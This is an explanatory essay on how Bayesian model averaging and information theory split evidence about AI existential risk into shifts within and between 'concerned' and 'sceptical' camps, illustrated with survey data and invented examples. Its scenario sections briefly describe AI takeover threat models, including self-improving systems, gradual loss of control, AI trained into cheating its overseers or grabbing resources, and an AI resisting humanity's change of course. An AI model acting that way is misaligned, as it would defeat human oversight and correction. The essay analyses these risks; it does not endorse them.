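# Mixture views of AI risk: why new evidence moves opinion inside camps more than between them

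## What does it mean to call a view about AI risk a mixture?

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century that kills most people or permanently ends human control over the future. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites one estimate of 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and one of effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning.

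To call a view about AI risk a mixture is to treat it as a set of more specific scenarios, each weighted by how likely it seems. Many people who fear a catastrophe think it could happen in more than one way, and people who doubt it doubt it for different reasons. A new result can therefore make one scenario more likely and another on the same side less likely, while hardly changing the balance between the sides.

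### Belief, odds and evidence

A probability here is a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly someone expects a claim to be true. It can't be a frequency, because we can't repeat the century and count how often a catastrophe happens. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the probability for the claim to the probability against it. A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4.

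A likelihood runs in the other direction. It is the probability that a hypothesis gave to an observation before anyone made the observation. A hypothesis can give an observation a high likelihood and still be improbable, either because it started out improbable or because its rivals predicted the same thing just as well. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, puts the pieces together:

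new odds = old odds × (likelihood under hypothesis A ÷ likelihood under hypothesis B)

The fraction in brackets is the Bayes factor. Suppose a person holds odds of 1 to 4 on A against B, and then sees an event that had a probability of 60% under A and 30% under B. The Bayes factor is 2, so the odds become 1 to 2, and the person's belief in A rises from 20% to about 33%. A Bayes factor of 2 is one bit of evidence, a factor of 4 is two bits, and a factor of 1 is zero bits, even if the event was dramatic.

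### Camps and weights

A camp is a group of scenarios that share a broad conclusion about AI risk. The concerned camp contains the scenarios in which an AI catastrophe this century is a serious prospect, and the sceptical camp contains those in which it is very unlikely. A sub-scenario is an account within a camp that is specific enough to make some observations likely and others unlikely. Its weight is its share of the belief placed in that camp, and the weights in a camp add up to 1. Prudent people also reserve some weight, called a catch-all, for sub-scenarios nobody has described yet.

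The camp's overall probability for an observation is then the weighted average of what its sub-scenarios say:

P(observation | camp) = w₁ × P(observation | S₁) + w₂ × P(observation | S₂) + …

An invented sceptical camp puts a weight of 0.5 on "progress stalls", 0.3 on "society absorbs AI slowly" and 0.2 on "capable systems prove easy to align". The observation is that AI does a week of skilled programming without help by some agreed date. Its probability is 10%, 70% and 80% under the three sub-scenarios, so the camp's overall probability is 0.05 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 42%, which is not close to any of the three. The camp neither ruled the observation out nor expected it. Once the observation arrives, the weights inside the camp change (within-camp updating), and the odds between the camps may change as well (between-camp updating).

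Forecasters already make the estimates that go into such averages. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast roughly 52% higher cybercrime losses in 2031 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Anyone unsure how fast AI will progress has to average over these scenarios.

The same goes for "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the number up into a tree, and two people can agree on the total while disagreeing about the probability of every branch. Two of the branches carry no existential risk from AI: transformative AI never arrives, or it arrives and does not take over. In the third, a misaligned system takes over, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare. In the fourth, an aligned system takes over, circumstances change (rapid growth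 causes severe climate change, say), humanity wants a new course, and the system resists. The probability of doom by that fourth route is p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄, where p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that the system taking over is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that even an aligned takeover ends badly.

### What the concerned camp contains

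In the oldest well-known sub-scenario, one AI system improves itself until it is far ahead of every rival. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, traces the worry about rapid self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. The concern is no longer fringe, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic among its co-authors. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at the leading AI companies. If this sub-scenario is right, we would expect a leader to pull away from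 the field, possibly out of public sight, since 17 of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly keep their best research systems for internal use.

In the second sub-scenario, companies and governments hand over decisions to many AI agents, a few at a time, until people can no longer take back control. This can happen without anyone gaining a lead over the others. One of the six types of risk in *TASRA* covers roughly this kind of harm, where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that causes it.

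Another sub-scenario starts with training. Developers reward AI systems for succeeding at tasks, and a system may learn to succeed by any means, including cheating its overseers or taking resources it was not meant to have. This sub-scenario makes early, clumsy misbehaviour likely in systems well short of superhuman, which the first one does not particularly require.

Misuse is different again, because the AI does what its user wants. That user might be a terrorist, or a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks separately. They gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. With practical countermeasures, five remained above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralization of power. These percentages are not weights, since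 several of the risks can occur together and the percentages need not add up to 100%. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

### What the sceptical camp contains

A sceptic may expect progress to stall before AI becomes dangerous. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A stall is the sub-scenario most exposed to news about capabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* covers futures from a marked slowdown to a "Take-Off" with dangerously misaligned systems, but one of its key findings is that capabilities will keep increasing.

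AI can also keep improving while society adopts it slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, so the large economic effects will take decades, and people and organizations will keep control throughout. They call this the "median outcome" and decline to put probabilities on it. Since a median implies other possible outcomes on either side, even this essay, the best-known statement of the position, leaves room for more than one future.

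In the third sub-scenario, AI systems become powerful but not dangerous, because they turn out to be easy to align, or at least easy to switch off. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

These grounds can contradict each other. At a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argued together against the claim that AI poses an existential threat. Von Wendt (2023), who was openly unsympathetic to their side, tabulated their answers in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By his account, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future but would be safe because people would build it to be docile, while Mitchell thought AI would stay below human level for a long time. Fast progress would weaken Mitchell's argument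 but not LeCun's, which would be damaged far more by a powerful system that fought its operators.

### Do people really hold mixtures?

After studying concerned and sceptical forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute remarked that neither group is a monolith. But a varied group could still consist of people who are each certain of a different story, so this doesn't show that individuals hold mixtures. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) provides the best evidence about individuals. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide their probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. The five scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, AIs that training had accidentally made influence-seeking, AIs that pursue easy-to-measure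 goals in place of what people care about, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "Other scenarios", which is high given that the respondents think about this professionally. Individual answers varied a good deal, and every option had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more.

For comparison, if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average answer for each option would be 1/6. One sixth of the respondents would be 5/6 away from that average and the rest 1/6 away, so the average distance would be 5/36 + 5/36, or about 28 percentage points. Clarke and colleagues found between 9 and 18 points. So the respondents disagreed with each other, and most of them also spread their own belief over several accounts.

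In the same survey, 69% of the researchers said they had lowered their probability for the single-superintelligence scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues caution that this may only mean that other scenarios now seem likely to happen first. Either way, it looks like updating within a camp, because these researchers went on working on AI risk. The numbers are only a rough guide. The researchers answered in 2020, their median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and Clarke and colleagues concede that the scenarios were not cleanly exclusive. A probability conditional on catastrophe is also not quite the same as a weight, because it favours the deadlier accounts.

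A newer poll, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, suggests that the spread persists. It covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026. Their estimates for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. When the organizers asked where more effort should go, 43 of the 59 wanted more on takeovers by humans using AI, and on average the group leaned slightly towards less effort on takeovers by misaligned AI. These answers reflect which risks respondents think are neglected, so they do not give weights directly. The sample was also narrow. One commenter listed several clusters of concerned people with distinct outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause, and people who worry mainly about many interacting agents.

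Some published figures look like weights but are not. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) announced an expert panel whose average member, according to the first write-up, saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. The panelists had actually forecast what share of the panel would pick "rapid" as the best description when the time came. After critics pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report.

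### A camp is not a person

Field reports two clusters of beliefs that tend to go together among AI experts, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", but the experts themselves don't divide so neatly. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. The sceptical beliefs are also only weakly correlated. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement that AGI is too far off to worry about correlates at 0.22 with the belief that AIs will be mere tools and at 0.23 with confidence in the off switch. The survey is small and only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, so the exact correlations matter less than how far they are from 1.

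An organization can deliberately take more than one camp's view seriously. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sorts possible futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is a plausible outcome that a substantial scientific effort can prevent, and in pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic attached no weights to the scenarios and said it would spread its research across all three. It also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. If so, AI would behave well for now in both, and good behaviour today would have a Bayes factor near 1, meaning it would barely favour either over the other.

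Other positions fall between the camps because they combine premises from each. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart views on two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and organizational habit, that slow the transformation. In one corner they put people who believe superintelligence will overcome every bottleneck, including many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in a third, thinly populated corner, for people who take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research, but they think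 human and organizational change will set the pace of the transformation. They want a broad set of defences centred on society's resilience, with alignment as one part.

The chart doesn't give a probability of catastrophe, so it can't be used to place them in a camp, and they don't need to be placed in one. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He puts most of his probability on one sub-scenario and explicitly leaves some for a rival that the concerned camp takes very seriously.

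### What divides the speakers

In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what still separates the camps when each is so mixed inside. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running show with many guests from AI, and used a group of language models to extract each speaker's conclusions and premises. The models also sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. The researchers then compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For those, the models traced the conflict to its root divergences, meaning disagreements that do not depend on any other.

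| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root divergences |
|---|---|---|
| Causal beliefs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers talk mostly about facts but disagree mostly about mechanisms and predictions. This fits the mixture view, because a sub-scenario is largely a causal story and a forecast. Koçak and colleagues also found 38 distinct causal mechanisms on one side of the existential-risk debate and 32 on the other. The most prominent pessimistic mechanism, a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans, appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, compared with 106 pessimistic conclusions in total.

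Language models did the sorting, and two human coders checked the arguments extracted from thirty speakers. The speakers were podcast guests, who are not a random sample of any population. A root divergence also differs from a crux, which is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate of the risk. Koçak and colleagues study the reasons people give in public, and people sometimes keep a conclusion after abandoning the reason they gave for it.

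One of the study's pairs is LeCun and Yampolskiy, the two extremes from Field's survey. They agree about the current state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern of people developing countermeasures to threats applies to a failure that allows no second try. LeCun has three parallel arguments for his conclusion, so a result that refuted one would leave him two. Yampolskiy has only a single nested argument, but it concludes that nobody can guarantee safety permanently, so a few good years with well-behaved systems would do little to refute it.

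## How does one observation divide into a shift inside a camp and a shift between camps?

A result that counts against one scenario in a camp changes both the weights on the scenarios inside that camp and the odds between the camp and its rival. Statisticians face the same problem when several models could explain their data and they don't know which is right. Their standard method is Bayesian model averaging, and its formulas apply to camps unchanged.

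*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) explains the method with a late train. A slow freight train on the line probably caused the delay (60%), but the cause could also be a hailstorm (25%) or a serious accident (15%), and each would mean a different wait. The passenger only cares how long she will wait, so she should average the expected waits for the three causes, weighting each by the probability of its cause. If she assumed the freight train was to blame, she would have a 40% chance of being wrong about the cause. Similarly, someone with a mixture view of AI risk should average the probability of catastrophe across sub-scenarios, weighting each by how probable it is.

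### Three formulas

Take a camp with three sub-scenarios. Their weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the likelihoods they gave to an observation are L₁, L₂ and L₃. The camp's overall probability is the weighted average introduced earlier:

P(observation | camp) = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃

After the observation, the new weight of a sub-scenario is its old weight times its likelihood, divided by that sum:

new w₁ = w₁L₁ ÷ P(observation | camp)

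A sub-scenario therefore gains weight within its camp whenever the observation was more probable under it than under the camp on average, even if that probability was low. *Bayesian model averaging* (2015), a review of the method, gets the same result by applying Bayes' rule to whole models.

The Bayes factor compares the camps:

Bayes factor = P(observation | camp A) ÷ P(observation | camp B)

*Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) defines the Bayes factor for groups of statistical models in the same way, as the weighted likelihood of all models that include a given effect divided by that of all models that leave it out.

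The Bayes factor depends only on the two averages. If they are equal, the odds between the camps do not change, however much the weights shift inside each camp.

### The clustered laboratories

Suppose we observe that, on an agreed date, no leading AI laboratory is far ahead of the rest yet. This is unlikely under runaway takeoff, in which one system is supposed to leave its rivals behind. It is likely under gradual loss of control, and also under a stall, which gives the followers time to catch up. The numbers in this example are invented.

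| Sub-scenario | Old weight | Likelihood | Weight × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned: runaway takeoff | 40% | 0.2 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Concerned: gradual loss of control | 40% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Concerned: misuse | 20% | 0.7 | 0.14 | 26% |
| **Concerned camp overall** | | | **0.54** | |
| Sceptical: stall | 50% | 0.7 | 0.35 | 56% |
| Sceptical: slow absorption | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 29% |
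| Sceptical: easy alignment | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 16% |
| **Sceptical camp overall** | | | **0.63** | |

Of 1,000 imagined futures in which the concerned camp is right, 400 involve runaway takeoff, 400 gradual loss of control and 200 misuse. The laboratories stay close in 80 of the runaway takeoff futures, 320 of the gradual loss of control futures and 140 of the misuse futures, or 540 in all. Learning that the laboratories did stay close rules out the other 460, so the share with runaway takeoff falls from 40% to 15% (80 of 540). The same observation leaves 630 of 1,000 futures in which the sceptical camp is right. Someone who started with even odds between the camps now has 630 sceptical futures against 540 concerned ones, or 54% to 46%.

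The Bayes factor between the camps is 0.63 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.17 in favour of the sceptics, which is less than a quarter of a bit. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) reproduces a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys on which a factor between 1 and 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention". Inside the concerned camp, the odds of runaway takeoff against gradual loss of control started even and ended at 1 to 4, a change of two bits.

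For any one sub-scenario, the two shifts multiply. A person with even odds between the camps gave runaway takeoff a probability of 20% (half of 40%) and now gives it 6.8%, about 0.34 times as much. That factor is the product of a within-camp shift of 0.37, which is the sub-scenario's likelihood of 0.2 divided by the camp's 0.54, and a between-camp shift of 0.92, which is the same for every sub-scenario in the concerned camp. For gradual loss of control the product is 1.48 × 0.92, so its probability rises from 20% to 27% even though the probability of its camp falls.

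Real data can show the same pattern in a much more extreme form. Hinne and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 75 high-school students wrote every day for 30 days, some about positive emotions and some about the day's events, and answered a questionnaire on test anxiety before and after. The reanalysis compared ten models of the final anxiety scores, all equally probable at the start. Within the group of six models that included the student's gender, one model's share of the group's probability rose from 17% to about 74%, and four models' shares fell to almost zero. The group's total probability rose from 60% to 61%, a Bayes factor of 1.05.

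The data gave decisive evidence on whether earlier anxiety and the kind of writing mattered, but almost none on whether gender did. Every model without gender was matched by one that differed only by including it, so evidence on the other questions affected the models with and without gender alike. Camps of AI scenarios have no such built-in symmetry. The experiment shows that very large shifts inside groups can occur alongside a tiny shift between them, but it doesn't show how often this happens with AI.

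### What reweighting does to the estimate of risk

A Bayes factor near 1 makes it sound as if nothing much has happened, which is wrong if the sub-scenarios in a camp are not equally dangerous. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 60% under runaway takeoff, 20% under gradual loss of control and 10% under misuse. The camp's own risk estimate is the weighted average:

before: 0.40 × 60% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 34%

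after: 0.15 × 60% + 0.59 × 20% + 0.26 × 10% = 23%

So someone who belongs entirely to the concerned camp cuts their estimate by almost a third, from 34% to 23%, without moving towards the sceptics. If one laboratory had pulled far ahead instead, their estimate would have risen to 47%. The original 34% must be the average of 23% and 47%, weighted by the 54% and 46% chances of the two outcomes. Otherwise the person could have predicted which way their estimate would move on average and changed it in advance.

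For the person with even odds between the camps, the observation lowers the total estimate from 17.5% to 11.3%, assuming catastrophe has a probability of 1% under every sceptical sub-scenario. Most of the fall comes from the change in the camps' weights. Changing only those weights would lower the total to 12.2%, while changing only the odds inside the camps would lower it to 16.2%.

The two shifts can also move a person's overall risk estimate in opposite directions. Suppose a different observation has a likelihood of 0.9 under runaway takeoff and 0.3 under the other two concerned sub-scenarios. Its overall probability in the concerned camp is again 0.54, and if its probability in the sceptical camp is still 0.63, the Bayes factor is the same 1.17 in favour of the sceptics. But runaway takeoff now has 67% of the concerned camp's weight, which raises that camp's own risk estimate to 46%.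 The evenly divided person's total should therefore rise from 17.5% to 21.6%, even though the evidence favours the sceptics.

All of this assumes that the observation affects the risk only by changing how probable each sub-scenario is. The full formula in Hinne and colleagues also allows new information to change the forecast within a scenario. A passenger who knows that a freight train is to blame still revises her expected wait as the minutes pass. In the laboratory example, a close race might tempt companies to hand more decisions to AI, which would make gradual loss of control more dangerous as well as more probable. If the risk of catastrophe in that sub-scenario rose from 20% to 30%, the concerned camp's estimate would fall only from 34% to 29%.

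### How far the answer depends on the weights

Hinne and colleagues say the method's main challenge, which people often gloss over, is that its results depend on the starting weights. They suggest trying several sets of weights to see whether the conclusion still holds.

In the laboratory example, which camp the observation favours depends on how the concerned camp is divided between runaway takeoff and gradual loss of control. If misuse is fixed at 20% of that camp and runaway takeoff has 25%, the observation has an overall probability of 0.63 under both camps and favours neither. It favours the sceptics if runaway takeoff has more than 25%, and the concerned camp if it has less. Two people who agree on every likelihood can therefore reasonably disagree about which camp the observation favours.

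Real weights are scarce because, as Field points out, researchers lack data on which scenarios experts find most plausible. The best available figures come from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, where the average answer for each of the five named scenarios, including the single hostile superintelligence, was between 15% and 18%. If the other numbers in the example applied to these respondents, which is far from certain, the closeness of the laboratories would slightly favour the concerned camp. In the same survey, 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Evidence against a scenario that someone has nearly dismissed won't change their overall view much.

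A weighted average can't lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged. So whatever the weights, the concerned camp's overall probability must be between 0.2 and 0.8, and the sceptical camp's between 0.5 and 0.7. The Bayes factor therefore can't exceed 3.5 in favour of the sceptics or 1.6 in favour of the concerned camp. Anyone who thinks this observation should change the odds tenfold must be assuming different likelihoods.

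The weights on the sub-scenarios also change as evidence comes in, so the Bayes factor has to be recalculated for each observation. Suppose the laboratories are still close a year later, and each sub-scenario gives this the same likelihood as before. The concerned camp now puts much less weight on runaway takeoff, so it gives the second observation a probability of 69%, against 64% for the sceptical camp. The same news that favoured the sceptics by a factor of 1.17 the first time now favours the concerned camp by 1.07. After a third such year, someone who began with even odds would lean very slightly towards the concerned camp, at 51%. This calculation overstates the effect of the later years because it treats each year as independent evidence, when laboratories that were close last year are likely to be close this year under almost any scenario.

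### Why not judge a camp by its best or worst member?

It would be simpler to skip the averaging and pick one sub-scenario to stand for each camp. A camp's supporters will be tempted to pick the one that did best, and its opponents the one that did worst. For the laboratories, the two shortcuts give very different results from the average:

| Rule | Concerned camp | Sceptical camp | Bayes factor |
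|---|---|---|---|
| Best sub-scenario | 0.8 (gradual loss of control) | 0.7 (stall) | 1.14 for the concerned camp |
| Worst sub-scenario | 0.2 (runaway takeoff) | 0.5 (easy alignment) | 2.5 for the sceptical camp |
| Weighted average | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.17 for the sceptical camp |

Judging by the best member gets the direction wrong, and judging by the worst makes weak evidence look much stronger than it is.

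Judging a camp by its best or its worst sub-scenario doesn't give a coherent forecast. The laboratories either stay close or they don't, so the probabilities of the two outcomes must add up to 100%. The concerned camp's averages do, at 54% and 46%. But its best sub-scenario for each outcome gave that outcome 80%, so judging the camp by its best sub-scenario treats it as having forecast 80% for whatever happens, while judging it by its worst treats it as having forecast 20%.

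Under the best-member rule, a camp can also improve its standing by adding an unlikely story that fits the evidence. Suppose the sceptics move 1% of their weight from "stall" to a new story in which the laboratories secretly agree to keep pace with each other, so that closeness is certain. Their best likelihood rises from 0.7 to 1, while their average rises only from 0.63 to 0.633.

Zhang (2009), in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*, defends the best-member rule by deriving it from two axioms. First, if every member of one hypothesis gives the data a higher likelihood than any member of its rival does, the data support the first hypothesis. Second, if the data support a narrow hypothesis over a rival, they also support any broader hypothesis that follows from the narrow one. The rule is attractive because nobody has to choose weights, which Zhang regards as external information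 and possibly arbitrary. In one of his examples, a new treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients, and the standard treatment's success rate was about 20%. The best-fitting rate above 20% makes this result 91 times as likely as the best-fitting rate at or below 20% does, and it is hard to object to calling that strong evidence.

For camps, though, the second axiom is hard to accept. The closeness of the laboratories supports gradual loss of control over every sceptical sub-scenario. If gradual loss of control is true, the concerned camp is right, so under the axiom the observation must support that camp too. This ignores that the same observation counts against runaway takeoff, which had just as much of the camp's weight. Zhang describes the Bayesian approach as better suited to the question "what should I believe?", which is the question for anyone who wants to know how worried to be. He also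 rejects the worst-member rule, which he says "clearly makes no sense". Even a hypothesis that covers every possibility, and so must be true, would fail under that rule if just one possibility had a likelihood of zero.

Kass and Raftery obtain the probability of the data under a broad hypothesis by "integrating (not maximizing)", which means averaging over the hypothesis's members. This average is the probability someone could have stated before seeing any data. Nobody knew in advance which concerned sub-scenario would do best, so a forecaster speaking for the whole camp would have had to say 54%. Kass and Raftery also show that the logarithm of the Bayes factor equals the difference between the two sides' scores under a standard rule for grading probability forecasts. The Bayes factor therefore measures which side predicted better, even if neither side's account is exactly true.

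Another unreliable shortcut is to compare the camps by their single most probable sub-scenario, because the result depends on how finely the scenarios are divided. After the observation, the evenly divided person gives 30% to a stall and 27% to gradual loss of control, which puts the sceptics ahead. If the stall is divided into "the data run out" and "the money runs out", at 15% each, the concerned camp is ahead instead, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

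Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, describe a similar problem in brain imaging. In their example, the data from ten people favour one model and the data from seven favour another. When a third model very similar to the first is added, the data from four of the ten favour it instead, so the first model drops to six and the second leads with seven. They solve this by sorting the models into families that don't overlap, adding up the probabilities within each family and comparing the totals. They also give each family the same starting probability, however many models it contains, so that a family can't gain just by being large.

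They tried this on 448 models of how three brain regions respond to speech, grouped into seven families of 64 by which regions received the sound directly. Assuming that every listener's brain worked the same way, one family was almost certainly the right one, but 16 of its 64 models remained serious candidates. The evidence settled which family was right but not which model within it, the reverse of what happened with the anxious students. When Penny and colleagues allowed listeners to differ, the result was less clear, with a 78% probability that this family was the most common.

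## Is most evidence bound to stay inside the camps?

Evidence is not bound to stay mostly inside the camps. In the laboratory example, the news moved opinion far more inside the concerned camp than between the camps because of the likelihoods in that example. Other likelihoods would have made it move opinion more between the camps. Information theory has an exact rule for how the information in an observation divides into two parts, and the rule doesn't require either part to be larger.

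### The chain rule

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about which camp is right. It is 1 bit for someone who gives each camp 50%, 0.72 bits at 80% to 20%, and 0.08 bits at 99% to 1%. The expected information in an observation is the average amount by which it will reduce entropy, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. An observation can't increase entropy on average, but a single outcome can. For example, a sceptic who is 80% sure may be only 60% sure after an alarming result.

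In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments by their expected information. As *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains, this is the same quantity as mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, which *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* gives in its general form. For camps it becomes:

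information about sub-scenarios = information about camps + information about sub-scenarios once the camp is known

This works because each sub-scenario belongs to exactly one camp. Anyone who knows that runaway takeoff is true also knows that the concerned camp is right, so learning the sub-scenario is the same as learning the camp and then the sub-scenario within it. Neither term on the right can be negative, so the only limit the rule sets is that an observation can't be expected to reveal more about the camps than about the sub-scenarios.

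In the laboratories example, with the same weights and likelihoods, a person who starts with even odds between the camps gives a 58.5% probability to the laboratories staying close. If they stay close, the odds become 54 to 46 for the sceptics, and the person's uncertainty about which camp is right drops from 1 bit to 0.996. If they don't, the odds become 55 to 45 for the concerned camp, and the uncertainty drops to 0.992. The average reduction is only 0.006 bits.

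There is more to learn inside the camps. Someone in the concerned camp has 1.52 bits of uncertainty about which of its three sub-scenarios is right, and can expect this observation to remove 0.242 bits of it. A committed sceptic can expect to learn only 0.019 bits, because the observation is about equally likely under each of the sceptical sub-scenarios. The average across the two camps is 0.130 bits.

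Now suppose the question is whether, before an agreed date, AI agents will black out a whole country for a week, either on their own or on a criminal's orders. The probabilities, again invented, are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 in the three concerned sub-scenarios and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1 in the three sceptical ones. The overall probabilities are 58% for the concerned camp and 11.5% for the sceptics. A blackout would therefore favour the concerned camp by a factor of 5, and its absence would favour the sceptics by a factor of 2.1, while the weights inside each camp would hardly change.

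| | Clustered laboratories | National blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information between camps | 0.006 bits | 0.184 bits |
| Expected information within camps | 0.130 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Share between camps | 4% | 98% |

For comparison, an observation that settled everything would supply 1 bit about the camps and an average of 1.50 bits about the sub-scenarios inside them, so 40% of its information would be between camps. There is more to learn inside the camps, which slightly favours within-camp updating even before we consider likelihoods, but this effect is much too small to explain the 4%.

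Some experimenters already add up the same two parts when they decide what to measure next. *Sequential Experimental Design for Predator-Prey Functional Response Experiments* (2019) is about how the number of prey a predator eats depends on how many are available. Several models could describe the predator, and each has unknown parameters, such as the time it takes to handle one prey. In one of the paper's methods, experimenters choose how many prey to offer by adding the expected information about the model to the expected information about the parameters given the model. In a simulation of four experiments, where the researchers knew which model had produced the data, the estimate of the handling time became steadily more precise. The probability of the correct model started at 25% and went to 45%, 62%, 52% and 47%. With enough data it would approach 100%, but for a while the researchers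 could keep learning about the parameters without getting closer to identifying the right model.

Which evidence is most useful depends on which of the two parts someone cares about. In an example from *Optimal experimental design*, a substance leaks from an unknown point in a square and drifts towards one corner, and the experimenter has a single sensor. The best places to put the sensor for locating the leak are quite different from the best places for predicting how much of the substance will later reach a given spot. Similarly, the best observations for learning how an AI catastrophe might unfold may not be the best ones for learning whether to expect one.

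### Why so much news resembles the laboratories

The main reason is that both camps contain sub-scenarios with much the same predictions for the next few years. The best demonstration involves *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. At a workshop that July, one of its authors, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology* and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none. The two sides then set out their shared views in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, while noting that they still disagreed "wildly" about the long term.

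They all thought, for instance, that by 2027 or 2028 AI might outscore human experts on most of the benchmarks then in use, and that in 2029 it might still occasionally fail to book a flight on an ordinary website. A record benchmark score counts against sceptics who expected progress to stall, but not against those who expected slow adoption. A failed booking counts mainly against people who expected a very fast takeoff. Each result would change the weights of views within one camp or the other without changing the odds between the camps much.

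Even when two groups agree on which outcome is more likely, though, their probabilities can differ enough to make the outcome worth watching. Both groups expected that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, only faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* group agreed "only barely". Suppose that "probably not" meant 60% to them and 98% to the sceptics. If strong AGI then fails to arrive, the Bayes factor is a modest 1.6 in favour of the sceptics' view. If it does arrive, the factor is 20 in favour of the *AI 2027* view. For someone who starts with even odds between the two views, the expected information about which is right is about 0.185 bits, as much as in the blackout example.

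They even agreed on what result would be decisive. If someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, both sides accept that the *AI as Normal Technology* framework has failed or is no longer useful. *AI 2027* considered this outcome more likely than not. But the test could take ten years, and people want to know what to think now.

Timing is a problem for the camps generally, because they are defined by what happens over a century and the available evidence is about the present. Suppose a concerned camp puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 34%, spread evenly over the years, and a sceptical camp puts it at 1%. One year without a catastrophe favours the sceptics by a factor of less than 1.01, and ten such years by only 1.05. If the concerned camp had put all of its 34% in the next ten years, a decade without a catastrophe would favour the sceptics by 1.5. Predictions with early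 dates are easier to test, and the people who make them deserve some credit for that.

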